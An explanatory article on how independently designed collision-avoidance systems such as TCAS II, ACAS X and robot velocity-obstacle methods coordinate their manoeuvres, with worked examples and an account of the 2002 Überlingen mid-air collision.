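# Compatible actions between independently developed AI agents with conflicting goals

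## How can two systems that each avoid collisions steer into each other?

An airborne collision avoidance system on board an aircraft tracks nearby traffic and, when it predicts a collision, tells the pilot how to manoeuvre. Large airliners have carried these systems since the 1990s. They work independently of air traffic control, as a last resort if flight planning and controllers' instructions have both failed to keep two aircraft apart, and they mostly act in the final minute before a predicted collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025 while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly one hundred, to roughly one collision in 650 million flight hours. Better radar, training and procedures contributed to this fall, along with the avoidance systems.

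Avoiding another aircraft is harder when the other aircraft is also taking evasive action. Two systems that are each excellent at avoiding collisions can still steer into each other, as two people do when they step to the same side in a corridor. Aviation engineers have worked on this problem for decades. The same problem arises whenever two agents, meaning systems that observe their situation and choose actions, must each choose without knowing what the other will choose.

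### Climb or descend

Engineers call the aircraft whose decisions they are analysing the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. "Intruder" does not imply fault, because each aircraft is the intruder from the other's perspective. An instruction to manoeuvre is called a resolution advisory, and its direction, up or down, is called its sense.

Take two aircraft flying head-on at the same height, 25 seconds from collision. That is inside the window of roughly 20 to 40 seconds in which, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), avoidance systems typically issue advisories. Each aircraft can climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, the usual rate for a first climb or descend advisory. Allow each pilot five seconds to react and ignore the moment it takes to build up vertical speed. Each aircraft then moves for 20 seconds at 25 feet per second, which is 500 feet. The vertical gap when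 they meet depends on the pair of choices:

| | Intruder climbs | Intruder descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownship climbs** | 0 feet: collision | 1,000 feet: safe |
| **Ownship descends** | 1,000 feet: safe | 0 feet: collision |

When either system is tested alone against an intruder that flies straight, climbing and descending each give 500 feet of separation, so the system passes whichever it chooses. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer one direction, but once the intruder has its own system, avoiding a collision depends on which direction each system chooses.

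If two aircraft each flip a coin to decide whether to climb or descend, they collide half the time. More generally, if one climbs with probability *p* and the other independently climbs with probability *q*, they choose the same direction with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Two copies of one system in identical positions have *p* = *q*, so this probability becomes ½ + 2(*p* − ½)², which is never below one half. If both always climb, they collide every time. Faster reactions and better flying don't change these probabilities.

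This is the worst case, and real encounters are usually less dangerous. Two aircraft are rarely at exactly the same height, and the system most airliners carry advises a climb or a descent, whichever it predicts will leave the larger vertical gap. That tends to send the higher aircraft up and the lower one down. The dangerous encounters are those where the two predicted gaps are nearly equal. Often only one aircraft has to act. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, both aircraft receive an advisory in only about 16% of cases.

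A convention is a rule for choosing among arrangements that would work equally well, and it helps only if both sides use the same one. In air traffic planning, for example, eastbound aircraft fly at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands. The reverse would work just as well, but if some pilots followed one version and some the other, opposing traffic would be back at the same altitude. Today's avoidance systems also exchange radio messages, so that when one aircraft chooses to go up or down, the other chooses a compatible maneuver.

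The rule "choose opposite senses" is right only when the aircraft climb or descend to avoid each other. If they meet head-on and turn instead, both should turn the same way, for example each to its own right. If one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. Katz and colleagues note that the best pairing is less clear when the paths cross. In every case, the two actions need to be compatible, meaning that neither undoes the other when both aircraft carry them out.

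### Three sources of trouble

In the simplest failure, shown in the table, both sides pick the same direction. EUROCONTROL's guide warns that without coordination, two systems could tell both aircraft to climb or both to descend, and so cause a collision. This is still possible with systems now used for drones. Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, studied DAIDALUS, avoidance software for unmanned aircraft that meets an industry standard but has no explicit coordination between aircraft. It can leave the pilot free to climb or descend, and the other aircraft's pilot has the same choice. The researchers had to add an assumption of their own to make their three-dimensional simulation work.

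Two well-designed systems can still steer into each other because designers usually model the intruder, meaning the other aircraft, as something that isn't trying to avoid a collision. For the newest airliner systems, designers computed the policy, which maps each situation to an action, against an intruder that accelerates at random, with no tendency up or down. A policy that is the best possible response to such an intruder can still clash with a second copy of itself, so the designers added a coordination step that heavily penalizes incompatible advisories when the system chooses an advisory.

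Two systems can also steer into each other when they have different information. The rule "the higher aircraft climbs" works as long as both systems agree on which aircraft is higher. Suppose the true difference is 20 feet and each system, through measurement error, places its own aircraft slightly above the other. Both follow the rule correctly, and both climb. Such measurement errors are common. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, list noisy sensors among the main reasons a robust system is difficult to build. Aircraft report rounded altitudes, and the bearing of an intruder on the cockpit display is typically off by up to 5 degrees and occasionally by more than 30.

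Timing, like measurement, can cause two collision-avoidance systems to steer aircraft toward each other. In one group of simulated encounters in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017), the two aircraft receive their first advisories at different moments and cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting, so the manoeuvres bring them closer together. In one example, they cross at 21 seconds and nearly collide at 39. These encounters are sorted by how they went wrong, so they show how this failure can happen but not how common it is.

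The last problem takes longer to develop. Each side keeps reacting to the other's latest move, and the pair never settles. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues at Boeing looked for this in 122,416 simulated traffic configurations, each with four aircraft crossing an area about 20 kilometres wide. The standards for such systems cover the manoeuvre that separates the aircraft but not the return to course, which each aircraft plans by itself. As a result, the aircraft made repeated and alternating manoeuvres, sometimes in cycles that the researchers call livelocks. With DAIDALUS and horizontal turns only, at least one aircraft had not reached its destination after 1,000 seconds in 1.6% of configurations.

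They then tried a convention that ranked the aircraft by identification number and let each one ignore alerts about any aircraft ranked below it. With DAIDALUS, the timeouts disappeared and the extra fuel burned fell from 9.7% to 4.8%. But aircraft came within 4,000 feet of each other more often, in 2.4% of configurations, up from 1.4%, while approaches within 2,000 feet became slightly rarer.

The same ranking also cut timeouts with ACAS sXu, a different system for small drones, but approaches within 2,000 feet rose from 4.1% of configurations to 20% in deliberately crowded simulated airspace. The researchers suspect that the new ranking contradicted priority rules already built into ACAS sXu. This explanation is unconfirmed, but it is a plausible example of two sensible conventions working badly together.

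### In what sense the goals conflict

Both systems aim to avoid a collision, but their goals conflict over which aircraft should leave its route. If the table includes a third option, "carry on level", both aircraft are safe as long as one moves 500 feet and the other stays level. Each system's goal is better served if the other aircraft moves, but if both carry on level for that reason, they remain on a collision course.

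Designers write this preference into the systems. The newer airliner systems assign a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to each issuing, strengthening or reversing of an advisory. Operators want to stay close to the prescribed flight path, so one proposal for a future helicopter version would have aircraft change speed instead of direction. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) found that speed changes reduced collision risk but were less safe and less efficient than turning or climbing.

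Conventions also determine who bears the burden of giving way. An aircraft keeps its identification number for life, so ranking by number would make some aircraft give way repeatedly. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues point out that random ranks would be fairer, but someone would then have to prevent cheating in the draw. Fairness is less pressing in aviation because a detour only uses some extra fuel, while a collision can destroy both aircraft. When giving way means a large loss, each side has a reason to hold out for the other to yield, which makes the problem different and harder.

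### Measuring the danger

Collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions: events in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. By the estimate that Katz and colleagues cite, fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The usual score for an avoidance system is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

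A ratio of 0 would mean the system removes all the risk, and a ratio of 1 that it changes nothing. For TCAS II, the system most airliners carry, Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cuts the risk about eightfold (a ratio of about 0.13) when one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold (about 0.016) when both have it and both pilots respond. A European study put the ratio at 0.049 for the decision logic alone. Both sets of simulations put the ratio far below 1, but they make different assumptions, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

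A system could lower the overall risk ratio while introducing a new way to collide, because the ratio adds together two kinds of risk. EUROCONTROL calls the risk unresolved when a collision was coming and the advisory failed to prevent it, and induced when there was no danger until the advisory created it. For example, the risk is unresolved if two aircraft about to collide at the same height both climb, and induced if they would have passed 300 feet apart but their advisories closed the gap.

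### From TCAS II to ACAS X

Work on collision avoidance systems sped up after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) describes how much of the early effort went into systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft, but these proved impractical. One problem engineers could not overcome was that the two aircraft's manoeuvres have to complement each other, as the climb-or-descend table shows. The FAA concluded that this requires a highly reliable communications link between the aircraft.

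The FAA decided in 1981 to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). A collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986 led Congress to require it, and TCAS II entered regular service in 1990. It issues only vertical advisories, which it selects using a long list of hand-written rules. Version 7.0 followed in the late 1990s, and the current version, 7.1, in 2008. At least 25,000 aircraft now carry TCAS II.

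Those rules became hard to change because a small edit could shift the collision risk and the number of false alarms in ways nobody could easily predict. So from 2009 the FAA funded a successor family, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table of numbers. For each situation, the table lists a penalty for every available advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest penalty. Computers calculate the penalties in advance using dynamic programming, which starts from the moment of collision and works backwards in time, finding the action with the best expected outcome at each step.

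ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues the same set of vertical advisories as TCAS II. The two have to work together because aircraft will carry TCAS for many more years. Standards from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, have allowed ACAS Xa since November 2022, under *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. European regulators allowed it in March 2025, though EUROCONTROL could not say at the time when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe.

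ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. Many of these cannot climb as fast as an airliner, so the system can also issue turn instructions. Standards bodies published its specification in December 2020, but as of April 2025 the system was not approved for European airspace. The Boeing simulations used ACAS sXu, a variant for small drones that was standardised in 2022.

The tables are large because they need an entry for every combination of inputs. The one for turns depends on seven quantities, including the distance to the intruder, its bearing and both aircraft's speeds. Researchers therefore compressed the tables from an early prototype of ACAS Xu into neural networks, which approximate the same costs in far less memory. The standardised ACAS Xu still uses tables. But the networks became a standard test for neural network verification, the attempt to prove mathematically how a network behaves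 across a whole range of inputs. They suited this because they were small and researchers could check them against definite right answers, such as whether a network always advises going up when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. When the Boeing researchers looked for such networks to speed up their simulations, every one they found could handle only a single intruder, which limits any wider claim based on them.

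## How do two aircraft pick opposite manoeuvres?

TCAS II and ACAS Xa, the two collision avoidance systems for airliners, use a very short radio message to decide which aircraft goes up and which goes down. The first aircraft to choose a direction sends the message, which instructs the other not to choose the same one. Engineers call this explicit coordination. Researchers have also designed rules for implicit coordination, in which each aircraft can calculate what the other will do, so no message is needed. Implicit coordination depends on stronger assumptions.

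### Choosing a direction

About once a second, TCAS II checks whether any nearby aircraft is a threat. It queries each aircraft's transponder, the radio device that also answers ground radar. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. From successive replies, the system estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. If this time falls below a threshold, and the aircraft are close in altitude or soon will be, the other aircraft counts as a threat. EUROCONTROL's guide gives a threshold of 30 seconds between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, and 35 seconds above that.

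The system then assumes that the intruder will fly straight on, and normally picks whichever of a climb or a descent leaves the larger vertical gap. But if one of them would take its own aircraft through the intruder's altitude, TCAS II picks the other, as long as that leaves a minimum gap, known as ALIM, which ranges from 300 feet at low altitude to 700 feet at the highest. It does this because pilots find altitude-crossing advisories unsettling, as they seem to point the aircraft towards the danger.

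TCAS II first fixes the direction of the advisory, then sets its strength. It selects the gentlest instruction that still leaves a gap of ALIM. This is often "Level off", which made up 64% of first advisories in EUROCONTROL's European data.

According to the FAA, TCAS II makes this choice exactly as it would against an aircraft without TCAS, unless it has already received a message from the intruder's own system.

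### A message that rules out one direction

An aircraft that has decided to pass above the intruder sends it the instruction "do not pass above". Engineers call this a complement because it limits the receiver to the remaining options. Each system checks for a complement before choosing a direction, and takes the opposite direction to the sender's if it has received one. Otherwise, it chooses based on the geometry of the encounter.

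The receiver still chooses how strongly to manoeuvre. If it is already well below the sender, it may only need to avoid climbing. The message also indicates whether the sender expects to cross the receiver's altitude. If so, the receiver's TCAS II treats the sender as a threat, even if its own altitude test hasn't yet raised an alarm. The FAA describes an exception in which systems from version 7.0 onward can overrule the other aircraft's choice to cross altitudes under certain conditions.

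The receiver does not reply. The sender repeats the message at least once a second for as long as its advisory lasts. If one message in ten went missing at random, the chance of losing five in a row would be one in 100,000. Repetition doesn't help if an aircraft's transponder has failed altogether, but then the other aircraft can't detect it either.

EUROCONTROL's guide describes the exchange between the two systems as "merely a straightforward announcement of intent", and remarks that "coordination" may be a misleading word for it because the systems do not negotiate. Neither can make a counterproposal or ask the other to reconsider. That seems sensible for an encounter that lasts about 30 seconds, including five for the pilot to react. A single message is enough, whereas a negotiation would need several to get through in the right order.

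The two systems almost always identify each other as threats at slightly different moments. The first to do so chooses its manoeuvre based on the geometry of the encounter and sends that choice to the other, which then chooses the opposite.

### When both choose in the same second

Sometimes both systems issue an advisory in the same one-second cycle. Neither has received a message from the other yet, so each chooses a direction from the geometry of the encounter, and they may choose the same one. If they do, TCAS II and ACAS Xa compare the 24-bit transponder addresses that identify the aircraft. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its advisory and the other reverses.

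For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on, with A at 15,012 feet and B at 15,008. They close at 0.2 nautical miles per second (720 knots), so the alarm comes when they are about 6 miles apart. Each has its own altitude to the nearest foot but receives the other's in steps of 25 feet, so both receive 15,000 feet for the other aircraft. A's system therefore places A 12 feet above B, and B's system places B 8 feet above A.

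In the 30 seconds that remain, a climb or descent at the usual 1,500 feet per minute would change an aircraft's altitude by about 586 feet, allowing for the reaction time and the time to build up vertical speed. A's system predicts a gap of 598 feet if A climbs and 574 if it descends. B's system predicts 594 and 578. Both choose to climb. If A has the lower address and both pilots respond as the designers expect, the encounter continues like this:

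| Seconds after the alarm | Aircraft A (lower address) | Aircraft B (higher address) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advises a climb; sends "do not pass above" | Advises a climb; sends "do not pass above" |
| 1 | Receives B's message, but keeps its advisory | Receives A's message and reverses: "Descend, descend NOW"; sends "do not pass below" |
| 3.5 | | Pilot starts to descend |
| 5 | Pilot starts to climb | |
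| About 14 | Gap reaches 400 feet, which is ALIM at this altitude; advisory weakens to "Level off" | Advisory weakens to "Level off" |
| 30 | Passes above B | Passes below A |

Without the messages, both aircraft would have climbed 586 feet and still been 4 feet apart when they met. The reversal causes very little delay. TCAS II normally waits at least five seconds before reversing an advisory, but its designers exempted the tie-break. In the example, B's new advisory arrives before its pilot would have started to climb.

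The address contains no information about which aircraft is better placed to climb. This usually matters little, because the systems are most likely to need a tie-break when the two directions are almost equally good. Here, the worse direction reduces each aircraft's predicted gap by at most 24 feet. The tie-break requires both sides to apply the same convention and have different addresses. EUROCONTROL mentions rare reports of aircraft flying with the wrong address in their transponder. If two aircraft had the same address, they would never reach the tie-break, because each system ignores any aircraft that has its own address.

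The same ranking determines which aircraft may change direction later if the encounter makes the first advisories useless. The lower-address aircraft may reverse once, and the other then has to reverse too. In ACAS Xa the higher-address aircraft may also reverse, but only while the other has no advisory, so in rare cases an encounter can contain two reversals.

With three or more aircraft, each pair coordinates separately, which can produce incompatible agreements. If A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, each pair has chosen opposite directions, but no three altitudes satisfy all three agreements. TCAS II therefore has extra logic for such cases. It looks for one path above all the intruders, below all of them, or between them, and can revise the advisory later. According to the guide, this path may leave less vertical separation than ALIM from some intruders. Fewer than 1% of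 advisories involve more than one threat.

### How often both aircraft receive an advisory

EUROCONTROL analysed twelve months of radar records from the late 2010s, covering just over 9 million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. It found 1,072 encounters in which TCAS II issued an advisory. Both aircraft received one in 170 of these encounters (15.9%), or about once per 53,000 flight hours.

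In some of the other encounters, the second aircraft had no TCAS II or its crew had switched off resolution advisories. The design of TCAS II also makes single alerts more likely. Many advisories arise when one aircraft is climbing or descending to level off 1,000 feet from another that is already flying level. TCAS II then uses a shorter time threshold on the level aircraft (22 seconds instead of 30 between 10,000 and 20,000 feet), so the climbing or descending aircraft tends to get its advisory first. If its pilot responds promptly, the level aircraft usually doesn't get one. Based on simulations, EUROCONTROL expects the same pattern with ACAS Xa.

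The tie-break seems to be much rarer than the double alert. The radars recorded only five reversals of any kind, and the guide does not separate tie-breaks from reversals made because the encounter changed. The true number could be higher, because a ground radar can easily miss an advisory that the system reverses after one second, before the antenna comes round again. Even fifty cases in a year of European traffic would be few, but designers include the tie-break because any one of them could end in a collision.

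### Coordinating without a message about intentions

TCAS II and ACAS Xa are both deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same advisory. In principle, an aircraft that knows the other's inputs and rule can therefore compute the other's choice. *Formal Verification of an Optimal Air Traffic Conflict Resolution and Recovery Algorithm* (Galdino, Muñoz and Ayala-Rincón) defines coordination as implicit if the only communication it requires is the aircraft broadcasting their position and velocity, so they send nothing about what they intend to do.

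Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, in *Coordination Logic for Repulsive Resolution Maneuvers*, turned the TCAS II rule into one that works this way. They started from a simplified mathematical version of the rule. It first estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance between the aircraft by the rate at which it is shrinking. If **s** is the ownship's horizontal position relative to the intruder and **v** its relative velocity, this gives

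τ = −**s**² / (**s** · **v**)

(The paper prints the fraction upside down.) For aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 0.2 miles per second, **s**² is 36 and **s** · **v** is −1.2, so τ is 30 seconds. The rule then predicts the altitudes at time τ and chooses as follows:

1. If the ownship is above the intruder and a climb would leave at least ALIM, climb.
2. If the ownship is below and a descent would leave at least ALIM, descend.
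3. Otherwise, take the direction that leaves the larger gap.

In many encounters, two aircraft that follow this rule choose opposite directions without exchanging messages. But the rule sometimes fails, because each aircraft considers only its own manoeuvre and assumes that the other will continue as before. Narkawicz and colleagues describe a failure in which an aircraft's vertical speed already exceeds what the advisory would require. The rule can also fail in a more ordinary situation, when both aircraft are descending.

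Suppose one aircraft is at 4,100 feet and the other at 4,000, with 20 seconds left. Both are descending at 20 feet per second, and ALIM is 300 feet. For simplicity, assume an aircraft can immediately switch to climbing or descending at 25 feet per second. If neither manoeuvres, the upper aircraft will be at 3,700 feet after 20 seconds and the lower one at 3,600.

A climb would take the upper aircraft to 4,600 feet, 1,000 feet above the lower one's predicted position. This is more than ALIM, so it climbs. A descent would take the lower aircraft to 3,500 feet, only 200 feet below the upper one's predicted position. This is less than ALIM, so it compares the two directions. A climb would take it to 4,500 feet, 800 feet above the upper one's predicted position, so it climbs as well. Each plans to pass over the other, which it expects to keep descending. Both climb 500 feet, so they are still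 100 feet apart when they pass.

### Why the modified rule gives compatible choices

In the modified rule, each aircraft works out the encounter from both points of view. It compares two joint plans: either the upper aircraft climbs and the lower one descends, or the other way round. For each plan it computes two gaps, one for each aircraft manoeuvring while the other flies on, and keeps the smaller. In the example, the numbers are:

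| Joint plan | Gap if only the upper aircraft manoeuvres | Gap if only the lower aircraft manoeuvres | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper climbs, lower descends | 1,000 feet | 200 feet | 200 feet |
| Upper descends, lower climbs | 0 feet | 800 feet | 0 feet |

Neither plan reaches the 300-foot ALIM, so both aircraft take the plan with the larger number in the last column. The upper aircraft climbs to 4,600 feet, the lower one descends to 3,500, and they pass 1,100 feet apart. Using the smaller gap also protects against one pilot failing to respond. Under the second plan, the aircraft would collide if the upper one descended and the lower one carried on as before.

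The general version of the rule also covers turns. Each aircraft has a preferred direction, which for vertical manoeuvres is up if it is above the other aircraft and down if it is below. Let *D* be the smaller gap if both take their preferred directions, and *D*\* the smaller gap if both take the opposite ones. There are two thresholds: *D*lim, the separation the designers want, and *D*col, the least they will accept. Each aircraft then goes through these tests in order:

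1. If *D* is at least *D*lim, take the preferred direction.
2. If *D*\* is at least *D*lim, take the opposite direction.
3. If *D* is at least as large as both *D*\* and *D*col, take the preferred direction.
4. If *D*\* is at least *D*col, take the opposite direction.
5. Otherwise, give no direction.

(The formula in the paper has a minimum in the third test where the explanation beside it calls for a maximum. The list follows the explanation.)

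The main theorem states that if both aircraft obtain a direction, then either both take their preferred direction or both take its opposite. So if their preferences are opposite, their choices are too. The paper doesn't print a proof, but the theorem holds because both aircraft apply the same tests to the same numbers and therefore stop at the same line of the list. *D* is the smaller of two gaps, which swap places when the ownship and the intruder swap roles, so both aircraft get the same *D*. The same is true of *D*\*.

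For the two aircraft to pick opposite manoeuvres, the rule has to break ties using something that differs between them. The paper's purely vertical version fails to do this when the two joint plans are exactly equal and both fall short of ALIM. Its last comparison then returns "up" for both aircraft, so both climb. The general version avoids this because in a tie it returns the preferred direction, which is up for the upper aircraft and down for the lower one.

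### Equal altitudes and unequal data

The theorem guarantees only that the choices will match the preferences, which are incompatible at exactly equal altitude. The paper defines the preferred vertical direction as the sign of the altitude difference and sets sign(0) to 1, which means up. Each aircraft computes a difference of zero, so each prefers to climb. If both are level at 4,000 feet with 20 seconds left, a climb puts each aircraft 500 feet from the other's predicted position. This passes the first test, so both climb to 4,500 feet and collide, even though the theorem holds.

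Setting sign(0) to −1 would only send both aircraft down. If the situation looks the same from both cockpits, any deterministic rule that uses only the aircraft's relative positions and speeds must give both the same manoeuvre. The rule needs something else to distinguish them, such as the transponder address, with a convention that the lower address climbs, or a compass direction, as in the convention that assigns different altitudes to eastbound and westbound traffic.

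Turns are easier to coordinate, because two aircraft that meet head-on are safe if both turn right. Narkawicz and colleagues define the preference for turns by the side on which the ownship would pass the intruder, as seen from the ownship. Both aircraft always compute the same side, which makes their turns compatible. The calculation needs more shared information, though, because each aircraft must know how steeply the other will bank. For each direction, an aircraft calculates the separation if only the ownship turns, if only the intruder turns, and if both turn, then rates the direction by the smallest of the three.

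The theorem also assumes that both aircraft have the same data, taken at the same moment. Ordinary altitude reporting already breaks this assumption. In the encounter at 15,000 feet, A and B each calculate that they are above the other, because each has more precise data on its own altitude than on the other's. Under the modified rule, both would therefore climb. When altitudes are reported in 25-foot steps, two aircraft in level flight can both make this error only if their true altitudes are within 12.5 feet of each other. About a quarter of aircraft in EUROCONTROL's radar data still report in 100-foot steps, which widens the margin to 50 feet. Air traffic control assigns round-number altitudes, so two aircraft that end up at the same level by mistake could well be that close.

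If each aircraft also used its own rounded altitude, both would compute with the same figures, but A and B would then tie at 15,000 feet and still need the address to choose opposite manoeuvres. Two systems can also disagree about which aircraft is higher if they read an altitude a second apart, since an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet per minute moves 20 feet in that time. Narkawicz and colleagues leave such data errors to future work.

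An explicit message makes agreement much easier. If aircraft A sends aircraft B the message "do not pass above", B only has to receive and obey it, regardless of whether their measurements agree or how A reached its decision. Without a message about intentions, both aircraft need compatible rules and data that lead them to the same conclusion.

### Does it have to be the same rule?

The simplest way to meet these conditions is to run the same rule on the same data, but two copies of a rule don't always produce compatible manoeuvres, and two different rules sometimes do. *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications* (Narkawicz and Muñoz, 2011) distinguishes independence from coordination. An algorithm is independent if it restores safety when the other aircraft flies straight on. Two algorithms are coordinated if they restore safety when both aircraft manoeuvre at once.

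Narkawicz and Muñoz prove that two different algorithms are coordinated if each always picks from a set of allowed manoeuvres and the two sets are coordinated. One such set is every velocity that takes the ownship past the intruder on the agreed side. Once someone has proved that the sets are compatible, each developer only has to show that its own algorithm stays inside its set. Narkawicz and Muñoz checked all their theorems with PVS, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

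The theory also shows that one published algorithm, Modified Voltage Potential, keeps aircraft out of conflict when the other aircraft uses either of two different algorithms, but not always when both aircraft use it. So a developer who tests a system only against copies of itself may find a clash that wouldn't occur with a competitor's system, or miss one that would.

Galdino and colleagues had proved a similar result for a single algorithm, KB2D, which resolves conflicts by changing heading and speed. For any conflict, there are two paths that just touch the protected circle around the other aircraft, one on each side. Their proof, also checked in PVS, shows that both aircraft always select the same side, because their positions relative to each other are exact opposites. The proof treats aircraft as points that change course instantly over a flat earth, which Galdino and colleagues call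 unrealistic but typical of systems that look about five minutes ahead and keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. The simplification would matter much more in the last 30 seconds before a collision.

### Sharing the correction between robots

Mobile robots face the same problem many times a minute, often with machines they can't exchange messages with. A common method is for each robot to choose a velocity outside the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other robot kept its present velocity. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, showed why two robots oscillate when both use this method.

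Suppose two robots approach head-on, each passing to its own right. They will clear each other if their opposite sideways speeds add up to at least 1 metre per second. Each assumes the other will go straight, so it moves aside at the full 1 metre per second, and the total is twice what they need. At the next step, each finds that the other's swerve is enough on its own and returns to its direct path. The total falls to 0, and they are on a collision course again.

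The solution is for each robot to make half the correction. It chooses the average of its current velocity and one that would avoid the collision without any help. In the example, each moves aside at 0.5 metres per second, which together makes the 1 metre per second needed. If either went straight again, the other's 0.5 wouldn't be enough, so each stays on its new course. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots following this rule neither collide nor oscillate, provided they pass on the same side. Choosing the safe velocity closest to the current one normally ensures this. In a perfectly symmetrical meeting, left and right are equally close, so the robots need a convention such as "keep right", much as aircraft at equal altitude need the address.

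The shares don't have to be equal. One robot can have priority and make only 20% of the correction while the other makes 80%. But the shares have to add up to 100%, so both robots need to know the split. If each believed that it had priority and made only 30%, they would make 60% of the correction and collide. In simulations, the method steered hundreds of agents through crowded spaces. The later paper *Independent Navigation of Multiple Robots and Virtual Agents* (Snape, Guy and colleagues, 2010) also has each robot take half the responsibility and assume that the other takes the rest. *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* (Snape, van den Berg and colleagues) presents another version for robots that sense their surroundings and act without communicating.

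In TCAS II, each aircraft plans a manoeuvre that should be enough even if the other flies straight on, rather than half of a shared correction. The system tells the pilots to level off once the gap is large enough. Both aircraft may move further than necessary, but neither relies on the other pilot doing anything. A robot that makes only half the correction relies on the other robot to make the rest, so it would move only half as far as it needs to avoid an unattended trolley rolling across the floor. Van den Berg and colleagues therefore have the robot make the original, full correction for objects that don't react, which requires it to know which of the things around it are also trying to avoid a collision.

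## What happens when one side does not follow the agreed manoeuvre?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had working TCAS II collision avoidance systems, which had correctly chosen opposite directions. The Boeing's crew descended, as their system advised. The Tupolev's system advised a climb, but its crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to.

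### The last minute

In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the events from the flight recorders and data from the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Both aircraft were flying level at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths, with the Boeing some 50 feet lower. The controller in Zurich should have separated them at least a minute before he did. He was alone at two workstations and busy with a third aircraft. Because of maintenance work, his radar screen did not show a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by telephone.

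| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic 10 nautical miles away | TCAS gives the same warning |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises "Climb, climb"; pilot starts to descend | TCAS advises "Descend, descend"; pilot starts to descend within about two seconds |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the advice to climb; captain replies "He is guiding us down" | |
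| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction, then wrongly says the other aircraft is on the right | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises "Increase descent"; pilot complies |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports the descent by radio; controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises "Increase climb"; crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The two advisories were compatible. There were 36 seconds between the advisories and the collision. In that time, a pilot who responds as the designers expect changes height by about 740 feet. The table below uses that figure for the manoeuvres TCAS first advised, and the height the Tupolev really lost for its descent:

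| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs** | about 800 feet apart | about 1,500 feet apart |
| **Tupolev stays level** | about 50 feet apart | about 800 feet apart |
| **Tupolev descends** | about 1,100 feet apart | collision |

In practice, TCAS would have told the pilots to level off once the gap was large enough. Even so, the Boeing's descent would have prevented the collision if the Tupolev's crew had ignored both TCAS and the controller and flown straight on. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but the BFU concludes that it too would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. However, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

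### Two rules about whom to obey

The Tupolev's captain had reasons to trust the controller. His aircraft's operations manual described looking out of the window and following air traffic control as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. But it also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. The Boeing's operator based its training on FAA guidance, which clearly told pilots to follow TCAS. ICAO's procedures left the decision to the pilot's "best judgement". The BFU called the regulations "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" and listed them among the causes of the accident.

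The crews therefore had no shared convention for which instruction took priority. The captain may also not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advisory. If he thought TCAS was advising only his aircraft, descending would have seemed as good as climbing. The Tupolev's crew had never practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had, but their exercises did not include a controller who contradicted it.

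The controller did not know about either advisory, because TCAS did not send them to his screen and he depended on the pilots to report them by radio. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. The BFU recommended that pilots follow an advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It also recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically.

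### Why TCAS did not reverse

Both aircraft carried version 7.0 of TCAS II, which could reverse its advisories. Neither system issued a reversal, which would have instructed the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to continue descending. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for EUROCONTROL, describes three weaknesses in the reversal logic, and all three applied at Überlingen.

One condition for a reversal was a minimum height difference. A system that had advised a descent could switch to a climb only when its own aircraft was already at least 100 feet above the other. The rule prevented needless reversals, but two aircraft descending together at similar speeds may never get that far apart. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev and the Boeing were still within 100 feet of each other in height. The BFU concluded that the conditions for a reversal were never met.

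Version 7.0 also calculated as if its own pilot were obeying. Before reversing an advisory, it compared the gap predicted under that advisory with the gap predicted under the opposite one. The Tupolev's system therefore based its prediction on a climb that the crew was not flying, which made the existing advisory look better than it was.

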